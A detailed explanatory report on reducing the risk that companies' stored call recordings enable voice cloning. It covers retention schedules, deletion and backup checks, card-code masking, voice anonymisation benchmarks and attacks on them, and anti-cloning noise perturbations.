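A schedule starts with a list of reasons. For each kind of call, the company writes down why it needs a recording and how long that reason lasts. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which draws on answers from 764 organisations, recommends a similar list that some of them use, called a "data deletion matrix". It also describes an organisation that could not work out separate periods for its different activities, and so applied the longest one to all of them.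 The list for a company that sells by telephone might look like this:

| Reason for keeping the call | What to record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the audio | The whole call | The legal period |
| Proof of a contract made by telephone | The part in which the customer agrees | Until the time limit for a lawsuit has passed |
| Quality checks and training | A random sample | Until a supervisor has listened, six months at most |
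| Threats, or a caller in danger | From when an employee starts the recording | Until the incident is over |
| Complaints that arrive soon after a call | The whole call | A few weeks |
| None | Nothing | – |

Like the British bank in the earlier example, the company can sort most calls by the number dialled or the menu option chosen, as long as agents can correct a call's label before they finish with it.

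The company then switches off recording for calls that the list gives no reason to record, such as questions about opening hours. Some phone systems have a setting for this, such as the one Switch Medical offers surgeries, which records only the extensions they choose. Companies can also let callers decide. Microsoft's *Consent-Based Recording for Voice Interactions* (2026) announced a feature that asks callers who reach an automated agent for consent before recording begins. If a caller declines, the call continues unrecorded, even after a transfer to an employee.

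Quality checks need only a sample of calls. If 5% of calls contain a mistake, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%, whether the company took ten thousand calls that month or a million. Ringover's *Déterminer le pourcentage d'appels enregistrés* shows administrators where to set the percentage of calls that its telephone system records. Eckoh's *Secure call recording* describes the same option, along with recording only particular teams. Even a 5% sample of 10,000 five-minute calls a day produces nearly 42 hours of audio daily, probably more than supervisors will ever hear.

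The CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), a table of retention periods for French employers, recommends keeping training and quality recordings for six months at most. It suggests that a supervisor listen within days, write up the findings and delete the audio soon afterwards. The company may keep the write-up for up to a year. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2345* reports that the CNIL also fined a call centre in June 2024 that had recorded every call for training, evaluation and disputes, because random and selective recording would have been enough for training.

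For a sale, the company records only the part of the call in which the customer agrees to the contract, the limit the CNIL set for Cosmospace. The agent starts the recording, states the product and the price, and asks the customer to accept. Aphaia's *Recorded telephone conversations for the establishment of a contract* notes that the company must also show it has no other way to prove the contract. A company that emails the terms and lets the customer accept them online would struggle to show that, and does not need the recording.

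Lawyers disagree about how much recording the CNIL allows for proof. JD Supra's *Navigating New CNIL Sanctions* describes systematic recording as justified where it is necessary to prove a contract or its performance. Under the CNIL table, recording to prove a contract may be neither systematic nor permanent, so selective recording is the safer course in France.

Each class of call then gets its own retention period, counted from a date the system already holds, such as the day of the call. The CNIL gives five years as an example for a sale. Audio from customers who enrol in voice recognition needs a very short period. When employers use biometrics to control access to a building, the CNIL lets them keep a raw voice recording only until they have computed the template.

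Finally, the software attaches a deletion date to each recording and erases the file when that date arrives, without waiting for approval. The company should keep calls with an uncertain label for a few weeks instead of deleting them immediately, so that staff have time to find a misfiled call and move it to the class that the law requires the company to keep.

### What the card industry did about security codes

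Call centres already keep card security codes out of their recordings. Customers who pay by telephone often give this three- or four-digit code, which is printed on the card, and anyone who has it and the card number can try to spend the customer's money. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security rules, forbids companies to store the code once the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. The ban also covers call recordings, as the council explains in *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* The rules are looser for the card number. The council sets no minimum or maximum period for keeping it, but requires a policy that limits storage to what the law or the business needs.

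The council's *Protecting Telephone-Based Payment Card Data* (2018) describes two main ways to keep codes out of recordings. In the first, called masking, the customer types the card details on the telephone keypad. Each key makes its own tone, and software can easily turn a recorded tone back into a digit, so masking equipment replaces the tones with a flat sound before they reach the agent or the recorder. The equipment sends the digits to the payment company, while the agent sees asterisks on the screen and can keep talking to the customer.

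In the other method, pause-and-resume, the customer reads the details aloud while the recorder is off. The agent stops and restarts it with a button, or the software stops it when the agent clicks on the payment field and restarts it when the agent submits the payment.

Both methods sometimes fail. Some masking equipment has to detect a tone before it can replace it, so the start of the tone may be recorded. Agents forget to pause, which leaves the code in the archive, or forget to resume, which loses the rest of the call and may break a legal duty to record. Automatic pausing fails if an agent can take the payment outside the usual screen. The council recommends that companies using pause-and-resume check their recordings regularly, preferably weekly. Eckoh says that pause-and-resume has a higher error rate, but it sells masking and gives no figures.

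A company cannot cut a customer's voice out of a call the way it can cut out a card code. The code takes a few seconds, comes at a predictable moment, and adds nothing to the recording's value as evidence. Pausing the recording whenever the customer speaks would leave only the agent's half of the conversation, which could not show what the customer ordered. Masking works for card codes because customers can enter the digits on a keypad, separately from their speech, but masking cannot separate a customer's words from their voice because both are in the same sound.

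Companies can still use parts of the method. They can pause the recorder while the customer is on hold, which would have kept Teletext Holidays from recording couples' private conversations, and stop it when the menu transfers a caller to an outside number. They can also move the sensitive step out of the call. Some payment systems text the customer a link to a secure page, and a company could send a contract for acceptance the same way.

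The card rules also include a fallback for when a company has a legitimate reason it can't remove the codes, such as a legal duty to keep the whole call. The company must justify this in detail and reassess the risk at least once a year. The council's 2018 guidance suggests moving the recordings to storage with no network connection, requiring two people to open it, and releasing only one recording at a time. This fallback suits voices better than masking because it is meant for recordings that still contain the sensitive part.

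### A schedule for 10,000 calls a day

Suppose a company takes 10,000 calls a day, every day of the year, and each customer calls four times a year on average. It therefore has

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 365}{4} = 912{,}500 \text{ customers}.$$

If it keeps every call for five years, it stores 10,000 × 1,825 = 18.25 million recordings. Now suppose it has good reason to keep only a tenth of its calls for five years. It keeps another 5% for 90 days as a quality sample, and the remaining 85% for 30 days in case of complaints:

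| Class | Calls a day | Days kept | Recordings stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 1,000 | 1,825 | 1,825,000 |
| Quality sample | 500 | 90 | 45,000 |
| The rest | 8,500 | 30 | 255,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,125,000 |

The archive shrinks by 88%. To see how many customers that removes, divide the recordings by the customers, which gives an average of 2.33 stored calls each. If calls arrive at random and the long-term calls are spread evenly over all customers, the share of customers with at least one call on file is

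$$1 - e^{-2.33} \approx 0.90.$$

The archive has nearly nine-tenths fewer recordings, but it still holds recordings of about 824,000 of the 912,500 customers. The real share would be somewhat lower because some people call every week and others hardly ever call, but most customers would still be in the archive.

The result is very different if the long-term calls all come from the same tenth of customers, as they might at a bank where only some customers trade shares. Virtually all of those customers have a call on file. The other 90% make only the short-lived calls and average 0.365 stored calls each:

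$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (1 - e^{-0.365}) \approx 0.38$$

The number of files is the same in both cases, but about 480,000 fewer people are exposed in the second. The company's choice of period for the ordinary calls also matters much more there:

| What happens to the remaining 85% of calls | Recordings stored | Customers on file, long-term calls spread evenly | Customers on file, long-term calls from one tenth |
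|---|---|---|---|
| Kept 90 days | 2.64 million | 94% | 66% |
| Kept 30 days | 2.13 million | 90% | 38% |
| Kept 7 days | 1.93 million | 88% | 21% |
| Never recorded | 1.87 million | 87% | 15% |

Shortening the 90-day retention period to 7 days removes about a quarter of the files. It also cuts the number of people on file by more than two-thirds if the long-term calls come from one tenth of customers. If those calls are spread evenly across customers, the number of people hardly falls, and the company would do better to reconsider which calls it keeps long-term. It might, for example, replace recorded proof of each sale with a written confirmation. If a law requires those recordings, the company has to rely on security instead.

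These measures do little to protect agents. If the calls kept long-term were shared evenly among the staff, an agent who takes 40 calls a day on 220 days a year would add 880 recordings a year to the long-term archive. Routing those calls to a small team would keep the other agents' voices out of it.

### Where deletion fails

Backups can undo the deletion schedule. Suppose the company in the example copies its whole archive every night and keeps each copy for a year. A call that the archive deletes after 30 days then stays in the backups until day 395. The backups would hold about 3.4 million of these ordinary calls, more than the whole live archive. About 99% of customers would have a call on file, even in the favourable case.

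Half of the data protection authorities that answered the EDPB raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for removing a person's data from backups and waited for a newer copy to overwrite the old one. Some said they could not change part of a backup that they had to preserve whole. The EDPB accepts that altering backups may be unwise, since they protect against ransomware and other damage, but it expects organisations to track erasure requests and reapply them whenever they restore a system.

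Regulators differ on whether data that should be erased can stay in backups. The ICO's *Right to erasure* allows this for a while if the company puts the data "beyond use", which means using the backup for nothing else and overwriting it on an established schedule. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, the Polish regulator says that organisations must also delete the data from backups and should choose systems that let them do so. The Polish position makes more sense for voices, because putting a backup beyond use doesn't stop a thief from copying them. Keeping backups of calls for a month instead of a year would remove most of the problem, and destroying the key to encrypted backups can make old copies unreadable.

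Copies held by contractors are harder to see. In November 2022 the music service Deezer reported that its users' data had appeared on the dark web. The CNIL's *Data breach* (2025) explains that Mobius Solutions, which had run advertising campaigns for Deezer, still had a copy of data on more than 46 million users after the contract ended. Mobius said that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. The CNIL held Mobius responsible because the data was on its own systems alongside other customers' data, and fined it €1 million. Mobius had also used the data to improve its own service without instruction from Deezer. The case did not involve recordings, but a call-centre contractor could keep a copy of a client's calls in the same way. The ICO says that a company that erases someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate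 effort.

Employees also copy recordings. Switch Medical's system lets surgery staff download a recording to a PC, where the automatic three-year deletion presumably won't remove it. Analysts export calls to transcribe them, managers attach them to complaint files, and developers copy them to train models. WithPCI, a website that reproduces the card standard with its guidance, lists backups, removable storage devices and audio recordings among the places companies often overlook when looking for stored card data. It also warns that people may have moved data from its original location. Staff can usually play calls from the archive, so the company can switch off downloads for most of them.

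If recordings go into tamper-proof storage before anyone has classified them, a company may have to keep some longer than it needs to, because it can usually extend the lock on a file but not shorten it. It should therefore lock new calls for the shortest period it uses and extend the lock for those it must keep longer.

Holds for lawsuits and investigations outlast their purpose when nobody is responsible for ending them. The security camera entry in the CNIL's table is a good model. The employer removes the disputed footage from the system, logs the removal, and stores the footage separately until the case ends, while deleting the rest on the normal date. A company can do the same with calls, and give each hold a named owner and a review date, since the lawyers who asked for the hold may not think to mention that the case has ended.

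### Checking that the recordings are gone

The card standard requires companies to check at least once every three months that their deletion has worked, according to the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security requirements. The EDPB advises organisations to verify that they have erased data and to be able to demonstrate it. A deletion job's success report is weak evidence of erasure, because it covers only the files the job was set to delete.

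A better check is for the company to take a random sample of expired calls from records outside the archive, such as its telephone bills or switchboard log, and search for each one in the archive, the latest backup, the analytics store and the contractors' systems. If it finds none of 300 calls, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of expired calls remain in those places. Testing the link in the customer's record is not enough, because the link can stop working while the file remains.

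The company can also use the schedule to work out how many files it should have. The company in the example should hold about 2.1 million recordings, and no ordinary call should be older than 30 days. If it finds three million recordings, or an ordinary call from last year, something has failed. It can also ask each contractor for the number of recordings it holds and the date of the oldest. Those figures are easier to check than a general assurance that the contractor deletes data on time.

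Restoring a backup to a test system shows whether deleted calls come back. A company can also have an employee call each line and say an agreed phrase, then look for those calls after their deletion dates. The log of these checks should hold call numbers and dates but no audio.

### What customers, staff and investigators lose

Deleting recordings after 30 days may leave customers without proof of what an agent promised them. If an agent offers a discount in early March and the first bill arrives in mid-April, the company has already deleted the recording. It could keep billing calls for 90 days and delete the others sooner. Extending the period for every ordinary call would raise the share of customers on file from 38% to 66% in the favourable case. Alternatively, the agent could confirm the offer by text message during the call, so that customers have their own evidence.

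Partial recording can also favour the company, because the last two minutes of a sales call contain the customer's agreement but not any misleading claim that led to it. A company that has had complaints about its sales staff should hesitate to record only the ending, unless supervisors also check whole calls in the quality sample. Once a customer complains about a call, the company should not delete the recording, even if it would help the customer more than the company. The ICO's guidance also lets an organisation refuse an erasure request when it needs the data for a legal claim.

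Staff lose some protection against abusive callers and false accusations when calls aren't recorded. Letting employees start the recorder by hand helps only partly, because a threat may come before they reach the button. Recording every call in full, holding it for a few weeks and letting employees mark the ones to keep preserves the start of the call, but it puts every caller in the archive for that time. A surgery that often deals with abuse may reasonably accept this on its reception line and still leave other lines unrecorded.

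Fraud investigators have the strongest case for keeping calls longer. An impostor may change the address on an account in January and empty it in June, and the victim may not notice until July. Only the January recording would let investigators hear who made the change. A company could therefore keep calls that change an address, telephone number or payee for longer than balance enquiries. Investigators may also want earlier genuine calls for comparison, but keeping one for every customer would preserve the collection of voices that the retention schedule is meant to reduce. Customers can instead provide a new voice sample when they report the fraud.

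A company can estimate some of these losses by checking its playback log for how old recordings were when staff last played them. If in two years nobody has opened a balance enquiry more than 60 days old, there is little reason to keep those calls longer than 60 days. The log is a poorer guide to fraud, because a company may go years without needing an old recording, yet a single one could settle a case worth more than all the others.

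## Removing the speaker's identity from a recording

A company that needs only the words of an old call can transcribe it or have software speak the same words in another voice. Either method should stop a thief from cloning the customer's voice, provided the company deletes the original recording. Hiding who was speaking is harder, because people's wording and rhythm also identify them. The altered copy is also weaker evidence than the original.

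### Keeping only the text

The accuracy of a transcript is usually measured by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate varies widely. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a recogniser trained on audiobooks had an error rate of 1.85% on other audiobooks. In *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026), a system that processed no more than 1.3 seconds of speech at a time had a rate of 24% on short spoken requests.

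Neither test used telephone calls, for which the error rate probably falls between the two. Callers interrupt each other, and the line removes much of the sound that separates an "s" from an "f". But software that transcribes an archive can use the whole call as context. A five-minute call has roughly 750 words, so the two rates would produce about 14 and 180 errors. Before it deletes anything, a company should measure its own rate by having people transcribe perhaps 50 calls and counting the mistakes in names, amounts and dates separately.

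The transcript also loses who said what if the recording mixes both voices on one track. Software can estimate where one speaker stops and the other starts, but it is most likely to make mistakes on very short replies, such as a "yes" that may be the part of the call that matters. Recording each speaker on a separate track avoids this problem.

Transcribing a recording and reading the text out in a new voice removes almost all of the speaker's tone. Tomashenko and colleagues report that when a system did this to acted speech, the share of emotions that recognition software identified correctly fell from 71% to 31%. Guessing among the four emotions would have given 25%. A transcript of a sales call can therefore look polite even though the agent was bullying the customer. Hesitations may be lost too, and a long pause before "I suppose so" can help show how freely the customer agreed.

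What remains is still sensitive because callers state their names, illnesses and account numbers. Software can find and remove these details, but it misses many because of speech recognition errors. Kacprzak and colleagues tested five detectors on names, places, dates, email addresses and family relationships. The detectors scored 83 to 88 on accurate transcripts and 48 to 55 on machine transcripts, where 100 means no missed details and no false alarms. These detectors process only a few words at a time, so a program that processes the whole call should do better. A company should still treat redacted transcripts as personal data.

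### Giving the call another voice

Speaker anonymisation keeps a recording that people can listen to. The software takes the speech apart, swaps the component that makes the voice recognisable, and puts the speech back together. One of the standard systems that the VoicePrivacy researchers provide for comparison works like this:

1. A speech recognition network converts each short slice of sound into 256 numbers that represent what the person is saying.
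2. Another program traces the pitch of the voice over time.
3. A third network computes the speaker embedding, in this case 512 numbers.
4. The software looks through a pool of other people's embeddings, finds the 200 least like the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages them:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i$$

5. A vocoder generates speech from the original content, the original pitch and the new embedding $\tilde{x}$.

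The averaged embedding describes a voice that belongs to nobody in particular, but the software also keeps parts of the original speech that can reveal the speaker. The content numbers carry traces of accent and pronunciation, and the pitch curve preserves the person's intonation. Later systems try to remove these traces. One rounds each slice's content numbers to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which discards fine personal detail. Another multiplies the pitch and loudness of every speech sound by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4.

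The most thorough approach transcribes the speech and feeds only the text to a speech generator with an unrelated voice. The new recording contains none of the sound of the customer's voice, but it repeats every transcription error.

Replacing a speaker's voice uses the same technology as voice cloning, but with a different reference clip. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) uses the published cloning model XTTSv2 as an anonymiser without further training. The system in *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-second clip of one fixed speaker to make everyone sound like that person. For a call archive, one artificial voice for all customers and another for all agents would be a sensible choice, since listeners could still tell the two sides apart. If the company gave each customer their own replacement voice, anyone could pick out all the calls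 by one customer.

To disguise customers, the software in step 3 first computes their real speaker embeddings, a drawback that the engineering papers don't discuss. The company has to make sure it doesn't store the embeddings. Under the Illinois cases, merely running software that can compute them might also help a plaintiff argue that the company could identify callers by voice. LiveAnon and systems that work through text don't need speaker embeddings.

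### Shifting the resonances

An older method uses no neural network at all. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, which differ from person to person, and standard signal processing can estimate these resonances for each slice of speech. The McAdams method expresses each resonance as an angle $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi$ and moves it:

$$\phi' = \phi^{\alpha}$$

In the VoicePrivacy version, the software draws $\alpha$ at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each recording. An angle of 1 radian, which is about 2,500 Hz at 16,000 samples per second, does not change. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a resonance at 500 Hz rises to about 690 Hz and one at 3,500 Hz falls to about 3,280 Hz. The voice sounds clearly different.

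Software is much harder to fool, because the McAdams method changes one aspect of the voice by one number and leaves the pitch, timing and pronunciation alone. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) reports that a trained speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of 4.7% on McAdams speech, compared with 3.9% on untouched speech. The word error rate rose more, from 1.8% to 10%. The change also looks reversible, because someone who guessed $\alpha$ could apply the power $1/\alpha$ to move the resonances roughly back, and there are few enough plausible values to try them all. A company worried about cloning should not rely on this method.

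### How the VoicePrivacy Challenges test a system

Researchers have compared anonymisers in the VoicePrivacy Challenges since 2020. The organisers supply the recordings and test software, and teams submit systems. Most of the recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks read by volunteers. The 2024 privacy test used 1,496 clips from 40 of these readers. The emotion test used a smaller set of conversations performed by ten actors.

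Each test involves a hypothetical attacker who has some anonymised clips and wants to know who is speaking. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) initially assumed that the attacker could not use the anonymisation software. The later challenges assume that the attacker has it, along with several unaltered recordings of each suspect. The attacker runs these recordings through the software so that all the speech being compared is anonymised, and trains a speaker verification model on a large amount of speech anonymised the same way. Assuming access to the software is reasonable for a call archive, since a thief could buy or download the same product.

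The attacker's equal error rate measures privacy. A higher rate means better protection for the customer, up to the ideal of 50%. Usefulness has two measures, the word error rate of a speech recogniser on the altered audio and the share of emotions that software still recognises.

Anonymised speech is much easier to match to its speaker if the attacker knows which anonymiser was used and can train on its output. *TVTSyn* (2026) describes an anonymiser against which verification software trained on ordinary speech had an equal error rate of 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate fell to 14.6% for software trained on the anonymiser's own output.

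### What better attackers did to the results

In 2024, 13 teams submitted 36 systems. Only six kept the attacker's equal error rate at 40% or more, and two of those broke the rules. The best score, 49.5%, came from a system that simply transcribed the speech and synthesised it again from the text. A system that chose at random between that method and voice conversion scored 41.3% and preserved emotion better, with 47% recognised.

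Some of these scores were high more because the attacker was weak than because the anonymisation was good. The organisers later invited teams to attack seven of the systems, and *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers cut the equal error rates by 25% to 44%. The most successful team adapted a ready-made speaker verification model to the anonymised speech. The organisers give conflicting error rates after these attacks. Their 2025 paper puts the best anonymisers above 25%, but the conclusion of their 2026 paper puts four top systems below 20%. The plain transcription system, which had the best score in 2024, was not among the seven.

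For 2026 the organisers built a stronger attacker themselves. They trained it first on 9,000 hours of speech that software had converted from one voice to another, then on the output of the system under test. Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Listen to the Features* that a later correction to the test software lowered the equal error rates by about another 2.5 points on average. The table combines results from Tomashenko and colleagues' 2026 paper with tests Kim and colleagues ran under both sets of rules. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

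| What happens to the speech | Equal error rate, 2024 attacker | Equal error rate, 2026 attacker | Word error rate | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 70% |
| McAdams method | – | 4.0% | 9.4% | 55% |
| New voice, rounded content (standard system) | 34% | 18.6% | 4.7% | 38% |
| New voice, LiveAnon | 32.3% | 18.0% | 4.3% | 44% |
| Transcription and synthetic speech | 49.5% | – | 3.8% | 31% |

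The two attacker columns are not strictly comparable, partly because the 2026 test also pairs men's voices with women's. But the standard system's score nearly halved between the two tests, although the system itself did not change. A company that bought an anonymiser because of its 2024 score would have much less protection than it thought. Nothing suggests that attackers have stopped improving, and a thief who copies recordings today could still attack them with the methods available in 2030.

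Transcribing the speech and synthesising it again from the text seems to resist attack better. Kacprzak and colleagues' system gave equal error rates of 44% to 48% against an attacker that had also trained on converted voices. They appear to have done the last stage of the attacker's training on speech from the 2024 challenge, so it may not have learned the characteristics of their own system. There is still good reason to expect the advantage to last, because a system that keeps only the words leaves a future attacker none of the original speaker's sound to analyse.

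Another approach is to prove a limit on how much the output can reveal. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes an anonymiser of this kind that reached 41.2%, but it was tested against the 2024 attacker.

All these figures come from clear speech by one person at a time. Tomashenko and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested anonymisers on telephone calls, and that most cannot handle overlapping speakers. Earlier work they cite found that anonymising noisy, spontaneous speech sometimes distorted the words. A company therefore needs a separate track for each speaker and a trial on its own calls.

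### Preventing a clone

The 18% equal error rate measures how well the attacker in the challenge can use faint traces to link an altered clip to a known person. It doesn't measure how well someone could clone that person's voice. A cloning model copies the voice in the recording, which after anonymisation is the replacement voice. The remaining traces may be enough to recognise the customer but not enough to reconstruct how they sound.

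The closest available test used telephone calls. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, transcribed conversations from the Fisher corpus, paraphrased the text and generated it in new voices. Speaker verification software did no better than chance at matching the results to real calls by the same people. A clone of the new voice should therefore fail a bank's voice check, but none of these studies tested this directly by making clones from anonymised calls and playing them to such a check.

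Voice conversion of reasonable quality is therefore probably enough to prevent cloning, despite the weaknesses the attackers found. The converted recording may still keep the customer's pace and intonation, which could make an impostor a little more convincing to a relative. Text-based systems don't have that problem. Both methods protect the customer only if every copy of the original recording is deleted.

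### Hiding who was speaking

Removing the link between a call and a person requires much more. Rhythm can help identify a speaker, as two systems in the 2026 evaluation plan show. Both transcribe speech and generate it in an artificial voice, but one copies the original pitch, loudness and length of each sound, while the other lets the speech generator choose them. Across four languages, the attacker's equal error rate averaged 11.8% for the system that copied them and 40.5% for the other.

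A person's wording can also identify them. Aggazzotti and colleagues used a program to compare people's speaking styles from transcripts alone. To stop it from relying on subject matter, they chose pairs of calls in which the same person discussed different topics, or different people discussed the same one. The program could still match speakers after the software had replaced their voices. It improved as it processed more of each person's speech, and ten years of calls would provide plenty.

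Having a language model rewrite the transcript reduced the program's performance to roughly chance. This worked best when the model rewrote several turns at once, and a small model that a company can run on its own computers did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. But rewriting changed the meaning of the calls. On one scale of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, the rewritten calls scored between 0.58 and 0.74 against the originals. The program had also never been trained on rewritten speech, and the VoicePrivacy results suggest that a program trained on it would do better.

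The challenges have a related problem, because the volunteers read different books. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) reports that software could partly distinguish the readers using only the sequence of speech sounds, with an equal error rate of 32% after the speech had been transcribed and resynthesized. Some of the apparent voice leakage in the challenge results may therefore come from the books. What customers talk about, such as a particular loan or a long-running complaint, may also help identify them.

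The risk to one customer at a given equal error rate depends on how many people the attacker has to choose from. Suppose an attacker has an anonymised call, genuine recordings of 10,000 customers, and speaker-matching software with an equal error rate of 18%. The software will match the call to the right customer 82% of the time, but also to about 1,800 wrong ones. If the attacker has already narrowed the call to two people, the same software is quite useful. The equal error rate is also an average, and people with unusual voices may be much easier to identify than it suggests. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied a different measure to systems from the 2024 challenge and found leaks that the equal error rate had missed.

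Most call archives link each recording to a customer, so nobody needs to analyse the voice to learn who was speaking. Changing the voice in such a recording prevents cloning but does not make the data anonymous under the GDPR, and the company still has to delete the recording on time. A company needs to prevent identification from the audio itself only if it wants to publish or share calls without customer details, and it should assume that voice conversion alone won't achieve this.

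### What altered audio is worth as evidence

An altered recording can still help to settle what the parties said, but like a written note, it comes from a company that may be a party to the dispute. A customer can argue, perhaps correctly, that the software got a word wrong. Such errors are particularly hard to notice with text-based systems. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the synthetic voice pronounces "fifty" clearly, and the listener hears no mumble or crackle that might raise a doubt.

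An altered recording is nearly useless for showing who spoke. If a customer denies having placed an order, nobody can compare the voice with the customer's. Fraud investigators could learn from an altered call that someone changed an address, but not whether the same person rang again later. Altering a recording can also remove evidence of the speaker's tone. Software recognised almost none of the sadness in the output of several text-based systems, so a recording of a distressed or confused customer could come out sounding calm.

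The anonymised copy would also look like a fake to an expert. In Aggazzotti and colleagues' tests, a detector of synthetic speech accurately identified anonymised calls from only a few utterances. A company using such a copy in court would have to explain how it was made and show that the words match a recording that no longer exists. It should therefore anonymise only the calls it could do without as evidence. Where it is required to retain the audio, it has to keep the original anyway.

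### Sealing the original and working from the copy

A company can try to get the benefits of both the original and the altered recording by storing the original where almost nobody can open it and giving supervisors, analysts and contractors the altered version. If a dispute arises, it retrieves the original.

The arrangement limits how many people and systems handle the real voices. Most of the leaks described earlier came from ordinary working storage, often a contractor's, and an open folder of altered calls would give a cloner nothing, though it would still expose everything the callers said. The company still holds the voices of just as many customers, and a thief who gets into the sealed store gets all of them. The arrangement also fails if the telephone contractor records the original and leaves it on its own server, which is roughly what happened in Sweden.

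Sealing the originals makes most sense for calls that the company has to keep, and it can delete the other originals. The British bank in the earlier example could seal its share-dealing calls and delete the other originals after a few weeks, keeping altered copies only of the calls it still had a use for. A theft from the sealed store would then expose only the voices of customers who trade shares.

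Some researchers want to make anonymisation reversible, so that investigators with a key can recover the original voice. Tomashenko and colleagues suggest that authorised people could keep a secure mapping between the original and the altered speaker. For cloning, this carries much the same risk as keeping the original recordings, because anyone who steals both the key and the altered recordings can recover the original voices.

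Processing time is not a serious obstacle. LiveAnon needs about ten minutes on one high-end graphics card for an hour of speech, so a million five-minute calls would take one card about 590 days, or ten cards two months. It can also work during a call, with a delay of half a second. If a company used it only on the copy of the audio sent to the recorder, neither party would hear the delay, and the real voice would never reach the archive. That would suit calls the company records by choice, such as those it uses to train staff, though supervisors would hear less of the callers' mood.

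## Adding noise that is meant to block cloning

A protective perturbation is a small change to a recording, usually a faint added noise, that is meant to make cloning fail. Unlike anonymisation, it keeps the speaker's voice in the recording. This suits people who publish their own speech, such as podcasters, because their audience still hears the real voice.

Noise meant to block cloning is a weak defence for a call archive. It works well in its designers' own tests, but newer cloning models often copy the voice anyway, and a thief can usually defeat it by cleaning the audio first.

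### How the algorithm chooses the noise

Any loud hiss makes clones worse. A protective perturbation is meant to do more damage for the same loudness, because an algorithm shapes it to mislead a cloning model. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, states the task as a minimisation, which in simplified notation is

$$\min_{\delta}\; S\big(x_0,\; G(E(x+\delta),\,c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta,\,x)\le L$$

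- $x$ is the recording to protect, as a list of numbers, and $\delta$ is a list of small changes to them, so $x+\delta$ is the protected recording.
- $E$ is the part of the cloning model that turns a clip into a speaker embedding.
- $G$ is the part that generates speech from that embedding, and $c$ is the text the thief wants spoken.
- $x_0$ is another genuine recording of the same person.
- $S$ is the score, from 0 to 1, that speaker verification software gives for the likeness between $x_0$ and the clone.
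- $D$ measures how different the protected recording sounds from the original, and $L$ is the most that listeners will accept.

The algorithm searches for the $\delta$ that makes $S$ as low as possible while keeping $D$ within $L$.

Researchers limit the noise in different ways. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) caps each change at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the largest value the file can hold. This cap is simple but does not match human hearing well, because noise that loud speech hides is obvious in a quiet passage. Xu's method relies on the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch. The software estimates how much noise the speech would hide at each moment and frequency, and after every step of the search it trims anything well above that level.

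Generating a full clone at every step would take too long, so most algorithms work on the embedding. Xu's algorithm picks a speaker whose embedding is far from the customer's, then adjusts the noise 80 times to make $E$ produce an embedding like that speaker's. The clone should then sound like somebody else. SafeSpeech shapes the noise so that a model learns little from the recording and produces output close to noise. This is also meant to stop fine-tuning.

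### AntiFake and SafeSpeech in their early tests

Comparisons usually start with AntiFake, which Zhiyuan Yu, Shixuan Zhai and Ning Zhang published in 2023. It tunes its noise against several cloning models at once so that the noise may also work on others.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the noise blocks cloning by models it was not made for. Verification software accepted no more than 6% of clones from the four models the noise was made for, but between 33% and 46% from two other models. Xu also tested AntiFake on ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service whose workings are secret, and verification software rejected 82% of the clones. But a program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the protected recordings only 2.3 out of 5. Recordings protected with Xu's own noise scored 3.4, and the software rejected 72% of their clones.

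Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech on ten cloning models. They made the noise with one of them, then fine-tuned that model and four others on protected speech. For a single audiobook reader, similarity to the real voice fell from between 0.47 and 0.67 to 0.20 or less. They counted anything above 0.25 as a successful clone. On a second collection with 18 speakers, two of the five models stayed slightly above that threshold. The noise also reduced similarity for five zero-shot models. For F5-TTS, it fell from 0.89 to 0.09. FishSpeech was the most resistant, with similarity falling only to 0.30.

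The researchers also asked 80 people to listen, and they scored clones made from protected speech 1.1 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.7 for clones made from clean speech. Nearly all of them recognised that the protected recording and the original had the same speaker, and they rated the protected recording's naturalness 3.2 out of 5. The noise was therefore audible, but most listeners would probably tolerate it.

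### Results on newer cloning models

Jin and colleagues, who were not proposing a defence of their own, tested several on a larger set of models. The table shows how often verification software accepted clones made from protected audiobook clips. POP and Enkidu are two other defences, and the last column gives results for random noise not tuned against any model.

| Cloning model | POP | Enkidu | SafeSpeech | Random noise |
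|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 34% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| F5-TTS | 88% | 81% | 36% | 16% |
| FishSpeech | 0% | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 93% | 85% | 69% | 82% |
| IndexTTS | 93% | 86% | 73% | 84% |
| Higgs TTS 3 | 90% | 87% | 86% | 74% |

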